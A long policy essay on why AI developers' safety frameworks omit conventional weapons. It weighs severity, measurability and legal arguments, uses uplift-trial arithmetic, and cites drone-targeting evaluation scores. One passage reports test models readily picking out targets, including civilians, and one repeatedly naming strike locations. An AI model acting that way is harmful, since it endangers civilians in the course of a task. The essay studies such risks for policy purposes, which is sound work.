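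So a developer can leave out homemade bombs without bending its criteria, but the frameworks' coverage of chemical weapons complicates this argument. In 1995 the Aum Shinrikyo sect, which had money and trained chemists, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. The attack killed fewer than twenty people and injured thousands, most of them lightly. Many truck bombs have killed more. OpenAI rates chemical threats as potentially less severe than biological ones and uses its biological tests as indicators for both. The usual justification for including chemical weapons is that AI could let unskilled people make weapons that only well-resourced states could make before, and that the worst possible attack is much deadlier than those seen so far. This is reasonable, but it means that developers judge chemical weapons by the harm they could do, while the case against covering bombs relies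 mostly on the harm they have done so far.

Suppose a state uses a model to improve the guidance of its missiles. A single missile may kill a few dozen people, but a war fought with thousands of them can kill tens of thousands, so whether the harm is severe depends on whether the developer assesses the missile or the war. Unlike help with a nerve agent, help with guidance could also reduce harm. A more accurate missile may kill fewer bystanders per strike, but it may also lead the state to strike more often.

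A major power that already has accurate missiles gains little that is net new, but a poor state that could suddenly afford them gains a lot, and OpenAI's wording about cost and type of actor would seem to cover that gain. The speed criterion is just as open to interpretation. A missile strike takes minutes, but a missile programme takes years, and its test flights give neighbours time to build defences or negotiate. A developer could in good faith exclude missiles by counting from the start of the programme, or include them by counting from the launch. A company that hopes to sell to the state in question has an obvious reason to prefer the reading that excludes them, and the criteria can't rule out that influence because they permit both readings.

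AI that automates weapons research, by contrast, might design weapons, test them in simulation and improve them with little human help, so quickly that one country gains a decisive advantage before its rivals can respond. No tool available in 2021 could do this, so the risk would be net new. The severity could far exceed 1,000 deaths, whether through a war or through threats made by the dominant country. The shift in the balance of power may also be impossible to undo. Of the four criteria, only plausibility leaves much room for doubt.

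OpenAI can't object that the harm from faster weapons research is too indirect, because it already tracks AI self-improvement. Faster AI research doesn't kill anyone by itself, but OpenAI includes it because a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities could have severe consequences that are hard to predict and may be impossible to remedy. Faster weapons research is dangerous for much the same reason.

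OpenAI's framework also has a research list for capabilities that fail some of the criteria but could still "cause or contribute to severe harm", and it includes nuclear and radiological weapons. Adding automated weapons research to that list would have committed OpenAI to studying the subject and publishing summaries where feasible, but not to setting a threshold. Insufficient severity is a weaker reason for leaving out automated weapons research than for leaving out pipe bombs.

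### Single events or total deaths

The judgement about homemade bombs depends on treating each attack separately. Take two invented cases, and multiply actors by uplift by deaths per success:

biological attack: 10 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100,000 expected deaths

conventional attack: 1,000 × 0.10 × 20 = 2,000 expected deaths

The biological danger is fifty times larger, so a developer that could work on only one should choose biology. But the conventional attacks still total twice the British figure for a catastrophe, even though none kills more than 20 people.

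The British register classifies individual events, so by its standard the hundred separate conventional attacks are not a catastrophe. OpenAI's definition is less clear, because it refers to the death or grave injury of thousands of people without requiring them to be victims of the same attack. OpenAI also associates its High level in biology and chemistry with an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks with known agents, and one of its concerns at the High level for cybersecurity is a larger volume of existing kinds of cyberattack. If more frequent attacks of a familiar kind can count as severe harm in chemistry and cybersecurity, more frequent bombings could count too.

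There is a good argument for treating bombings differently, and it has to do with warning. Suppose that none of the ten biological groups could succeed without the model. The chance that at least one succeeds with it is then

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096

or a little under 10%, if the groups' chances are independent. More than nine times out of ten nothing happens, and a developer with no safeguards would see nothing wrong. In the remaining cases, at least a million people die. The conventional example works the other way. On the same assumption of independence, the model adds about 100 successful attacks, and the number would almost always be between 70 and 130. The police would notice the increase long before it was complete, and the developer could tighten its rules. A comparison of expected deaths misses this difference, whereas the Frontier Model Forum makes the lack of adequate warning part of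 its case for special treatment.

The argument has limits. The police may notice more bombings without discovering that a model helped with them. A developer also cannot take back a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) once it has published them. Finally, small uplifts can add up unnoticed, which the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". If five models in succession each add 2 percentage points to the bombers' chances, each adds 400 expected deaths (1,000 × 0.02 × 20), well below 1,000, but together they add 2,000.

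The strength of the severity argument depends partly on the uplift. If the model's uplift to would-be bombers is 1 percentage point instead of 10, the conventional total falls from 2,000 deaths to 200. A small uplift seems more likely for a simple bomb, because the instructions are already easy to find, than for a guided drone that must find its own way to a target. A developer that makes the severity argument without ever having measured the uplift is relying on a guess.

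Some researchers outside the industry reject the restriction to single events. In a November 2024 draft of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues confined intolerable misuse to certain model capabilities. After workshops with people from universities, industry, government and civil society, they widened their definition to include harms that build up across many uses, such as large-scale discrimination. They warn that focusing too much on specialised thresholds can take attention away from current hazards.

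Yet Raman and colleagues also leave out conventional weapons. Their eight categories include CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, toxicity and socioeconomic disruption, but none covers explosives, missiles or targeting. They work at a university research centre at Berkeley that does not sell targeting software, so their omission suggests that people can overlook the subject without a commercial reason, even when they are deliberately looking beyond single catastrophes. This evidence is not fully independent, however, because they note that their categories already feature in most policies from developers and governments, and they may have inherited the gap from those policies.

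### When conventional force is the catastrophe

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has given some of the starkest warnings about conventional force, though the company has no threshold for it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) considers a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks it may be the most serious national security threat in a century, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) lists weapons systems alongside biological agents among the things such an AI could build on its own.

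Part of the danger Amodei describes comes from conventional weapons in enormous numbers. The UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* quotes his phrase "millions or billions of fully automated armed drones". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he counts such swarms among four tools that autocracies could use to oppress their own citizens, and he worries most that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Business Today (March 2026) reported his warning that a single leader could in theory control 10 million autonomous drones. He fears losing the check that human soldiers provide because they can refuse an unlawful order.

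This theory applies to coups as well as war. Someone who wants to seize a country by force normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse or warn others. The more of their work machines can do, the fewer people have to agree. A successful attempt would also give the new ruler the means to defeat any later resistance, so the harm could be irremediable even if the seizure itself killed few people. A standard based on deaths would fit this harm poorly, although the permanent loss of a country's freedom is surely severe.

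Developers could reply that these harms would come from states, which, unlike terrorist cells, are restrained by courts, legislatures and chains of command. But none of the published criteria excludes states. The Frontier Model Forum says that work on CBRN weapons concentrates on actors with few resources, which makes sense where a model would help those actors most. That focus doesn't make help to a powerful actor harmless. Amodei worries that the restraints within a state will fail once its rulers no longer need people to carry out their orders. Pointing to those restraints doesn't answer him, because it assumes they will hold.

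The better reply is that the danger would develop slowly. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and vice president at the Center for a New American Security, described a "battlefield singularity", in which combat becomes too fast for human thought, in an October 2025 interview with Rodriguez. He expects competition to push armies in that direction, but he thinks the shift will take decades. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small lead in AI models is supposed to become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics also matter. Ten million drones need factories, batteries and explosives, and other countries would probably notice the buildup. A pandemic started by a small group might give no such warning.

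This objection is serious, and it makes a sudden military takeover less plausible in the near future, but it doesn't settle whether the danger belongs in a framework. OpenAI's criterion is that a harm must be instantaneous *or* irremediable, so a slow change that nobody could reverse would still meet it. An army that took years to build could also be used in a coup within days. Scharre himself worries that AI in nuclear systems will create instability, and if it does, decades of gradual automation could still end in a sudden disaster. Software for targeting or planning can spread through an existing army much faster than factories can produce new drones.

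Amodei also hesitates over a threshold because he wants democracies to have some of these weapons. *Automating the Kill Chain* quotes his view that they have been key to defending Ukraine and would probably be key to defending Taiwan, although he also fears that they combine great power with little accountability. In a public statement about its dealings with the US Department of War, Anthropic similarly calls partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy. It says that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical too, but that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to power them. The company objects to unreliable systems and missing oversight, not to military capability itself.

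Someone who holds this view might well prefer rules on use, which can favour a democracy under attack over a dictator. But a threshold with exemptions for trusted users, like those in biology, could do the same. A weapon's legitimate uses don't justify leaving the capability unmeasured, though they are a reason to design the safeguards carefully.

Amodei's more recent essays omit the drone armies he warned about in January and March from their lists of risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, again uses cyberattacks and biological weapons as examples of misuse. Short lists in essays about the pace of AI development are weak evidence of what he considers important, but these do match the domains that developers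 usually cover. He could hardly have left out drone armies because he thought them too small to count as a catastrophe.

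## The case that military uplift is too hard to measure

Anthropic's reason for not testing its models on weapons research is how hard the capability is to assess, not how many people might die. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists weapons development among the fields of automated research that worry the company, but Anthropic tests only AI research, which the policy calls "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains". Meta gives a similar reason for keeping physical autonomy in its emerging category, and measurability is one of OpenAI's five criteria.

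If these companies are right, conventional weapons have no working threshold because nobody could tell when a model had crossed one. That would explain the missing threshold equally well whether a company had many military customers or none.

### How weapons research entered Anthropic's policy

In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for automated research that at first covered only AI research. It explained that a model that could speed up AI development might also be an early warning of automation in other fields. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher and one for a model that sharply accelerated progress. Anthropic's summaries of these changes don't mention weapons.

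*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's complete rewrite from February, widened the threshold from AI to several "key domains" and includes the words "weapons development". The claim that other fields are less tractable appears in the same table row. Anthropic therefore seems to have named the danger and excused itself from testing for it at the same time. It describes no earlier attempt to test models on weapons research, so the claim looks like a judgement made in advance rather than a conclusion drawn from a failed attempt.

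In its *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic wrote that the value at stake in automated research could be "a multiple" of that in its other threat models, which include biological weapons. In one of its scenarios, an authoritarian regime turns a lead in AI into an unexpected gain in military power. Yet all the test results in the chapter on automated research concern software engineering and AI research. Anthropic uses AI research as an "early proxy" for the other fields. Because Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace Anthropic's own researchers, the company concluded that the model could not automate research in the other key domains either, including weapons development.

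Anthropic's second risk report, in August 2026, still had no separate category for conventional weapons, although the company was by then seeing signs that its models' ability to do research was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the report's three threat models as misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

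### What an uplift trial needs

Developers already measure uplift for biological weapons, which helps in judging whether military uplift is too hard to measure. Anthropic has run a controlled trial in which participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but none of Anthropic's models, and the test group had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

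The control group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and people with the stronger Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. That was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 times for stronger protections, but Anthropic applied them anyway because, given the evidence as a whole, it could no longer rule out the need for them.

Anyone designing such a trial has to decide who the actor is, what they must do, what tools the comparison group may use, what counts as success, and how to assign people to the groups. Each choice limits what the result can show. Participants in Anthropic's trial wrote plans and did not make anything. The outcome was a grade, so an uplift of 2.53 does not mean that people with Claude were two and a half times as likely to succeed. Every participant in the Opus 4 group made critical errors.

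The result is also less precise than it looks. Anthropic gives the Opus 4 score as 63%, plus or minus 13 points. Leaving aside any uncertainty about the control group, that puts the uplift between 2.0 and 3.0 times, a range that includes the threshold of 2.8. Even in biology, where Anthropic has paid specialist firms to build its tests, the trial could not establish whether the model exceeded the threshold. Anthropic did not repeat the trial for Opus 4.6. In February 2026 it was still citing the old result, alongside automated tests of the newer model. Developers who call biological uplift "measurable" are therefore applying a fairly modest standard.

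### A trial with delivery drones

The same design would work for engineering. Suppose a developer wants to measure how much its model helps small teams write guidance software, without having anyone build a weapon. It could recruit engineering students in teams of three and ask each team to program a small delivery drone to land on a marked pad in a light wind. A random half of the teams would have the model, and the rest would have the internet and whatever older AI tools the developer chose as its baseline. A team would succeed if, after two weeks, its drone landed on the pad in at least eight of ten flights.

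Suppose also that 20% of teams would succeed without the model, and the developer wants to be able to detect a rise to 40%. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance (the "power" of the study) of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. The number of teams each group needs is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. With these figures,

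n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.24) ÷ 0.04 ≈ 78

or about 80 teams in each group and 480 students in all. If each student works for ten days and costs $500 a day, their time costs $2.4 million. That is a lot for a university and very little for a company with a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

Smaller effects require many more teams to detect, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. To detect a rise from 20% to 25%, the developer would need almost 1,100 teams in each group. Extra flights would not help much, since all of a team's flights depend on the same software. If each new model added five points and was compared only with the previous one, a trial with 80 teams per group would probably miss each gain. If every model was compared with the same fixed baseline, the gains would accumulate until a trial of ordinary size could detect them.

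A delivery drone is a harmless substitute because it leaves out most of what makes a weapon dangerous, including the explosive, but it also leaves out the people who would try to stop an attack. If the model doubled the students' success rate, that would show that it helps amateurs with guidance software, but not that it doubles the number of successful attacks. A graded plan for a bioweapon has much the same weakness, yet Anthropic bases safeguards on it.

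The claim that uplift is too hard to measure is therefore weak for small groups. Uplift in making homemade bombs would be even easier to measure, since experts could grade written plans, as Deloitte did, without anyone having to build anything.

### Why the method fails for arms programmes

Uplift to states is harder to measure. The drone trial can recruit many willing students who finish quickly, but national missile programmes are few, secret and slow. Even if all 193 members of the United Nations had comparable missile programmes and let a developer randomly choose which could use AI, each group would have only about 96 programmes. That is enough to detect a rise from 20% to 40%, but far too few to detect a rise from 20% to 25%. In reality, only a minority of countries design missiles, none of them would agree to random assignment, and the results would arrive years after the model was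 obsolete.

Success is also hard to define. A missile that gets through this year's defences may fail against next year's, and the defender may be using the same model to improve them. One side's uplift depends on how the other side responds, which no trial with a fixed task can capture.

A developer could test parts of the work instead and estimate the effect on the whole. Suppose that writing software takes up 20% of a programme's time and a model makes that work ten times as fast. If the other stages take as long as before, the new duration, as a share of the old one, is

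0.80 + 0.20 ÷ 10 = 0.82

so the programme finishes only 18% sooner. If software takes up 60% of the time, the same model cuts the total to 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46, less than half. The answer depends heavily on a share that outsiders rarely know, and that surely differs between a ballistic missile and a cheap drone. This is the measurement argument at its most convincing. A developer can find out how good its model is at a task without having any idea how much the task matters to the programme.

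But in March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop CBRN weapons, though nobody could have run a randomised trial on those programmes either. Anthropic's current threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons avoids the problem because it depends on whether a model can stand in for one of the few specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. A developer could apply the same test to missile engineers. It would need to compare the model with some of them, which is difficult and expensive, but it would not need access to a missile programme.

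### What developers can already test

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) reports tests that weaken the company's own claim about tractability. A team that looks for dangerous capabilities had models write flight software for a simulated drone, and scored them on how often the drone hit a vehicle or how close it dropped a payload to a target. Models also had to work out where a photograph was taken, or which social media accounts belonged to the same person. The table gives some of the results. Kimi K3 is a Chinese model with openly published weights, and the others are Anthropic's.

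| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits on a parked, easily visible car | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Hits on a car moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Hits across all nine settings | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Successful payload drops, hardest setting (moving target, gusting wind) | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |
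| Median error in locating a photograph | 181 km | 37 km | 47 km | 385 km | 384 km |

A threshold needs a test that separates weaker models from stronger ones and that the best models don't already max out. The guided-drone tests meet both conditions. Sonnet 5 fails almost all of them, Opus 5 manages the easier settings, and no model reliably hits a camouflaged or evasive vehicle. Anthropic could set a threshold at 50% hits on a moving car, for example, and Opus 5 would be just below it. That number would be arbitrary, but Anthropic has used such a number before. On one of its tests of AI research, a score of 0.6 is the point at which it can no longer rule out that a model equals an entry-level researcher, and the test's designer chose that score by judgement.

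The percentages rest on limited evidence. Each model's overall score covers 540 launches, but these came from only 45 separate attempts, with five attempts per setting and twelve launches per attempt. The simulation is also much simpler than the real world. However, the models worked without the internet or a human partner, and Anthropic regards the scores as a floor for what a person with the same model could achieve.

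Anthropic acknowledges that "we do not measure uplift directly". Its tests measure the models' ability and had no human participants, so they couldn't compare people who had the model with people who didn't. The photograph test comes closest, because Anthropic could compare the models with the best players of GeoGuessr, an online game of guessing locations, whose median error in a study by Haas and colleagues (2024) was 151 km. But the players saw different pictures, and comparing a model with people doesn't show how much the model helps people. For the test on social media accounts, Anthropic estimates that an analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read a typical sample, while Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to produce its whole assessment. This hints at large uplift for an intelligence agency with too few analysts, but Anthropic didn't test that in a trial.

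Gupta and Reddie have proposed benchmarks for target recognition and for coordinating autonomous systems. These would also measure ability, so a developer would have to add a human comparison group to measure uplift.

Some tests on military tasks measure only whether a model is willing to help. Vals AI, a testing company, asked models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images for *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026). The models usually complied and often picked out civilians. In one exercise, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra kept naming new locations even though 20 of its reports were followed by an image of the aftermath. According to *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026), about half of the commercial models identified targets as soon as the researchers asked.

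These results are alarming, but they are about behaviour. A model that readily marks civilians as targets could provide no uplift to an army that wants to hit soldiers. A model that refuses may be extremely good at the task, and a military customer may get a version that refuses less often. Compliance rates can help a company decide whether its usage rules work, but they can't show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

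Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases of real misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Conventional weapons development is one of the seven areas it covers. The investigators try to judge uplift by how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Unlike the simulations, these cases involve real people with real aims. But the investigators have no control group, so they have to guess what the same people would have managed without Claude, and the report includes only people whom Anthropic caught.

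### Thresholds that came before their tests

Judging by Anthropic's record, a developer doesn't need a very good test before it adopts a threshold. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, included a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. The company later said it had wanted "some threshold while we developed a better sense of potential threats". In October 2024 it decided that the level was too low to justify stronger safeguards and turned the threshold into a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and earlier preparation when a model reaches it.

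The company misjudged the level, and a sceptic could take this as a warning against setting thresholds too early. But it corrected the mistake in about a year, and it is hard to see what harm the mistake did in the meantime. A checkpoint would also suit conventional weapons well, because it commits a developer to investigate more closely but not to adopt safeguards that may prove pointless.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is an even better comparison, because AI research is the field the company considers tractable. In the update that added the threshold, Anthropic admitted that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large a safety margin models needed. It has since redefined the threshold several times. In February 2026, a model would have crossed it by compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. By July, the threshold would be met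 if models could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if progress had doubled for reasons that plausibly included automation. The company wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The tests have worked no better. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 Opus 4.6 had reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one set of AI research tests, and had scored 0.613 on another set, just over the 0.6 mark. Anthropic therefore had to rely on other evidence, including a survey of 16 of its technical staff, none of whom thought the model could probably become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. METR, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. By the summer the company's best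 task-based tests had stopped being informative, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report.

Biology has a similar case. Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model did not cross the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". After Anthropic released the next version, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* urged the company to develop new tests for this threshold with outside help and to expand the evaluations that people run. Anthropic had set the threshold without waiting for those tests.

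A defender of the measurement argument can fairly reply that AI research may be hard to assess, but it is still easier for an AI company to assess than weapons research. Anthropic employs hundreds of AI researchers, sees their work every day and can track how fast its own models improve, but it has no missile laboratory. Starting with AI research also makes sense because an acceleration there could bring on all the other dangers very quickly. If a company could monitor only one field, AI research would be a sensible choice.

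The reply justifies testing AI research first, but not using that test as a proxy for weapons, and Anthropic's own scores suggest that the proxy would be poor. Opus 5 is the best of the five models at guiding a drone to a target, but its median error on photographs is almost five times that of Mythos Preview. No single ranking of the models predicts both results, so a ranking by skill at AI research probably wouldn't either. A model could also be useful for targeting or drone software long before it reached the AI research threshold, so the warning would come very late.

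Anthropic does not use ease of measurement to decide which dangers to prioritise. Its February risk report lists its criteria: likely and serious damage, a clear role for AI, a plausibility check against history, and further considerations such as whether a threat would come without warning. In a proposal for legislation, Anthropic picks out biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research because the harm would be severe, hard to reverse and plausible in the near term. The company considers tractability only when choosing what to test within the category of automated research. Tractability could therefore explain why that category has no weapons tests, but not why Anthropic has no separate category for conventional weapons. OpenAI could make the argument more consistently because it requires a risk to be measurable, although its standard also admits risks for which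 it could build a test.

### Secret knowledge and government partners

Much of the information needed to test whether a model helps with advanced weapons is secret, and a developer can't grade answers against facts it isn't allowed to see. Developers have faced the same problem with nuclear weapons. Anthropic says it is working closely with the US Department of Energy, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, to make sure it models nuclear risks properly. Officials who know the secrets can judge a model's answers without sharing the secrets. The same partnership produced the nuclear filter that Khlaaf called security theatre, but her objection to the filter doesn't count against having cleared experts check a model's answers.

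Armed forces could play the same role for conventional weapons. Their engineers know how long a guidance problem normally takes to solve and which steps delay a programme. Developers lack this information, which they need to estimate uplift for a state. The Pentagon contracts already allow companies to receive sensitive information, and the remit of a US government taskforce on AI testing includes conventional military capabilities. But the armed forces would also be the developer's customers, and might not want it to publish the results.

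The nuclear partnership gives Anthropic government help with testing for nuclear weapons, but it did not lead to a nuclear threshold. Anthropic leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of its analysis because the materials are hard to get, which is much the same reason as Meta's. It does have a threshold for AI research, even though its tests there no longer reveal much. Whether a danger gets a threshold evidently depends on more than how easy it is to test.

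### Difficulty and neglect

Military uplift is hard to measure partly because developers have spent their money on other fields. Biology had no ready-made tests either, so Anthropic built its tests and threat models with Deloitte, SecureBio and Signature Science, and drew on an expert workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum. We should expect worse tests in a field without such spending. Anthropic's drone simulations also suggest that a first set of tests was feasible once somebody decided to build them.

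The difficulty of measuring military uplift is a poor explanation for why the frameworks first left out conventional weapons, because in 2023 developers had no mature tests for most of the dangers they did list. It better explains why the gap persisted, since a team with a limited budget will keep improving the tests it already has. But that still leaves the low spending on conventional-weapons tests to be explained. A company that mainly fears pandemics would put its money into biology, while a company that hopes to sell targeting software would have little reason to pay for a test that classifies its product as a hazard. Neither would have a test for conventional weapons, and both could truthfully say that the field is hard to assess.

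Since September 2026 this argument has been harder for Anthropic to make, at least about small groups. The company has tests that rank its models, and it has found people misusing Claude to develop weapons. It has also added new classifiers, automated filters that detect and block requests related to weapons development. Anthropic concedes that the filters will make mistakes, because the same engineering has peaceful uses, but argues that "it is better to implement something and iterate on it" than to leave the risk unaddressed. It has not explained why that reasoning should apply to a filter and not to a threshold.

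## The case that weapons are for states to regulate

A developer might filter suspicious requests and still believe that it should not decide how far its models may help an army. Nearly every country has promised by treaty never to possess biological or chemical weapons, so a company that limits help with them is backing a decision governments have already made. But states may lawfully own missiles, rifles and armed drones and use them within the laws of war. A company that set a threshold for those weapons would be deciding something that voters have left to ministers, generals and courts. If this is why the frameworks omit conventional weapons, a developer with no military customers would omit them too.

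Some of the companies' critics share part of this reasoning. Khlaaf and Myers West object that self-interested firms set society's tolerance for AI risk by default, and a firm that limited military power would be doing something similar. The Pentagon took a related position in 2026, when it demanded the right to use models for all lawful purposes.

However, none of OpenAI's five criteria or the Frontier Model Forum's selection features concerns whether a weapon is lawful. The legal explanation therefore has to be judged by how well it fits the lists that developers drew up.

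### How well the treaties fit the frameworks

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans states from developing, producing or keeping germs and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies a similar test to toxic chemicals, and its members also promise not to help anyone else do what it forbids. Both treaties require governments to apply the ban to private individuals as well. American law, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly help a foreign state or any organisation develop a biological weapon. A developer can therefore block such help without having a defence policy of its own.

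If the frameworks were based on the law, they would cover the weapons that states are prohibited from having and no others, but they only partly fit that pattern.

| Weapon | May states lawfully have it? | Large developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | No, for members of the two conventions | Most have working thresholds |
| Nuclear | Yes for five members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, no for the others | Some list it; Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have no working threshold |
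| Offensive cyber tools | Yes; no treaty bans them | Most have working thresholds |
| Blinding lasers | No, for members of a 1995 protocol, including the United States | No threshold |
| Anti-personnel mines | No, for members of a 1997 treaty, which the United States, Russia and China never joined | No threshold |
| Missiles, rifles, armed drones | Generally yes | No working threshold |

Cyber capabilities fit this argument worst. States may build tools for breaking into foreign networks, and the American armed forces have a command for such operations, yet most large developers treat the ability as a severe hazard. Nuclear weapons also fit badly, because the United States lawfully owns thousands of them. A defender of the argument could reasonably reply that a nuclear threshold is aimed at everyone outside the five recognised nuclear powers, but a developer could aim a missile threshold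 at selected actors in the same way.

The law also forbids some conventional weapons that the frameworks ignore, such as lasers designed to blind people permanently. Developers presumably think that blinding lasers could never hurt enough people to warrant a threshold. That is a good reason to leave them out, but it is based on the severity of the harm rather than the weapon's legal status.

### What governments review

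Governments have procedures for deciding which new weapons their forces may use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers ask, for instance, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at military targets without also hitting civilians, and whether it causes needless suffering. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974. Only a minority of states seem to carry out reviews regularly, and they don't have to publish the results.

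The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The directive doesn't ban these weapons. It exempts several kinds of defensive system from the senior review, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

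Both procedures examine a particular weapon held by a particular army. Suppose a chatbot could write good guidance software for cheap drones. If an army built a drone with that software, its lawyers would have to review the drone, but neither procedure would require anyone to assess how many other people could now build one. A capability threshold addresses that question, which the lawyers would not have considered, so a developer that set a threshold would not be overruling them.

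Some researchers doubt that states have even their own systems under control. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that no binding standards govern how armed forces design, validate or deploy AI. That seems too sweeping, since the directive does bind the Pentagon, but their complaint is mainly about technical content. A rule that depends on whether a weapon is "fully autonomous" provides no way to check whether a targeting model trained in forests will recognise vehicles in a desert. It also misses most systems already in use. They would apply extra oversight to any system that relies on machine learning and contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if it only advises. They want AI researchers to help write such rules, but the rules would still regulate military systems,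 which is compatible with the view that companies should leave armies to governments.

Export law comes closer to regulating what a chatbot may tell its users. Under the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations, a company generally needs a licence to give foreigners technical data on weapons, meaning information required to design, build, operate or repair them. Showing such data to a foreign visitor inside the United States can count as an export. The rules exempt general engineering principles and information already in the public domain. A wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

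How these rules apply to a model is unsettled. A chatbot might assemble a working guidance design entirely from public textbooks and papers, and lawyers could argue about whether the result is still public information. But the rules give developers a reason to test for weapons abilities, because a company that doesn't know whether its model can produce controlled missile data can't know whether it is exporting any. Such testing leaves the government's power to grant or refuse a licence intact. The export rules also don't cover an American who asks for the same help in the United States.

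The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The preamble justifies this mainly on the grounds that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state and that international law is a better framework for regulating AI in war. A developer could cite both reasons for leaving military use out of its safety framework. However, the exclusion covers only systems sold or used exclusively for these purposes, so a general-purpose model that civilians use is not exempt just because an army also buys it.

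### The official risk lists

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names four risks that signatories must always assess for their most advanced models: CBRN attacks and accidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Conventional weapons are not among them. Signatories must also look for other serious risks to public safety and security, and the code's list of relevant capabilities puts CBRN abilities next to other abilities to acquire or spread weapons. A signatory could read that phrase as including missiles, or as including only weapons comparable to CBRN ones. The list also includes the ability to control physical systems. A developer could cite the code as a reason to cover armed drones, but one that ignored them would still have dealt with all four named risks.

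California's SB 53, which governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a much lower bar for severity than most developers do. A catastrophic risk under the law is one in which a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also fit one of three descriptions:

- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
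- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The truck bomb that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995 killed 168 people, more than three times California's casualty figure. Yet even if a model had given the bomber expert help, the attack would fit none of the law's descriptions, because the bomb was not a CBRN weapon and a person carried out the attack. The law also excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, which would cover many recipes for explosives. The casualty figure alone therefore can't explain why the legislature left out bombs.

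The law does cover some conventional attacks. If a model flew armed drones into a crowd on its own and more than 50 people died, that could qualify as murder without meaningful human oversight. Meta's drone-swarm scenario appeared three months after the law took effect in January 2026. The timing may be a coincidence, but a legal duty could have influenced Meta's decision to cover a conventional weapon.

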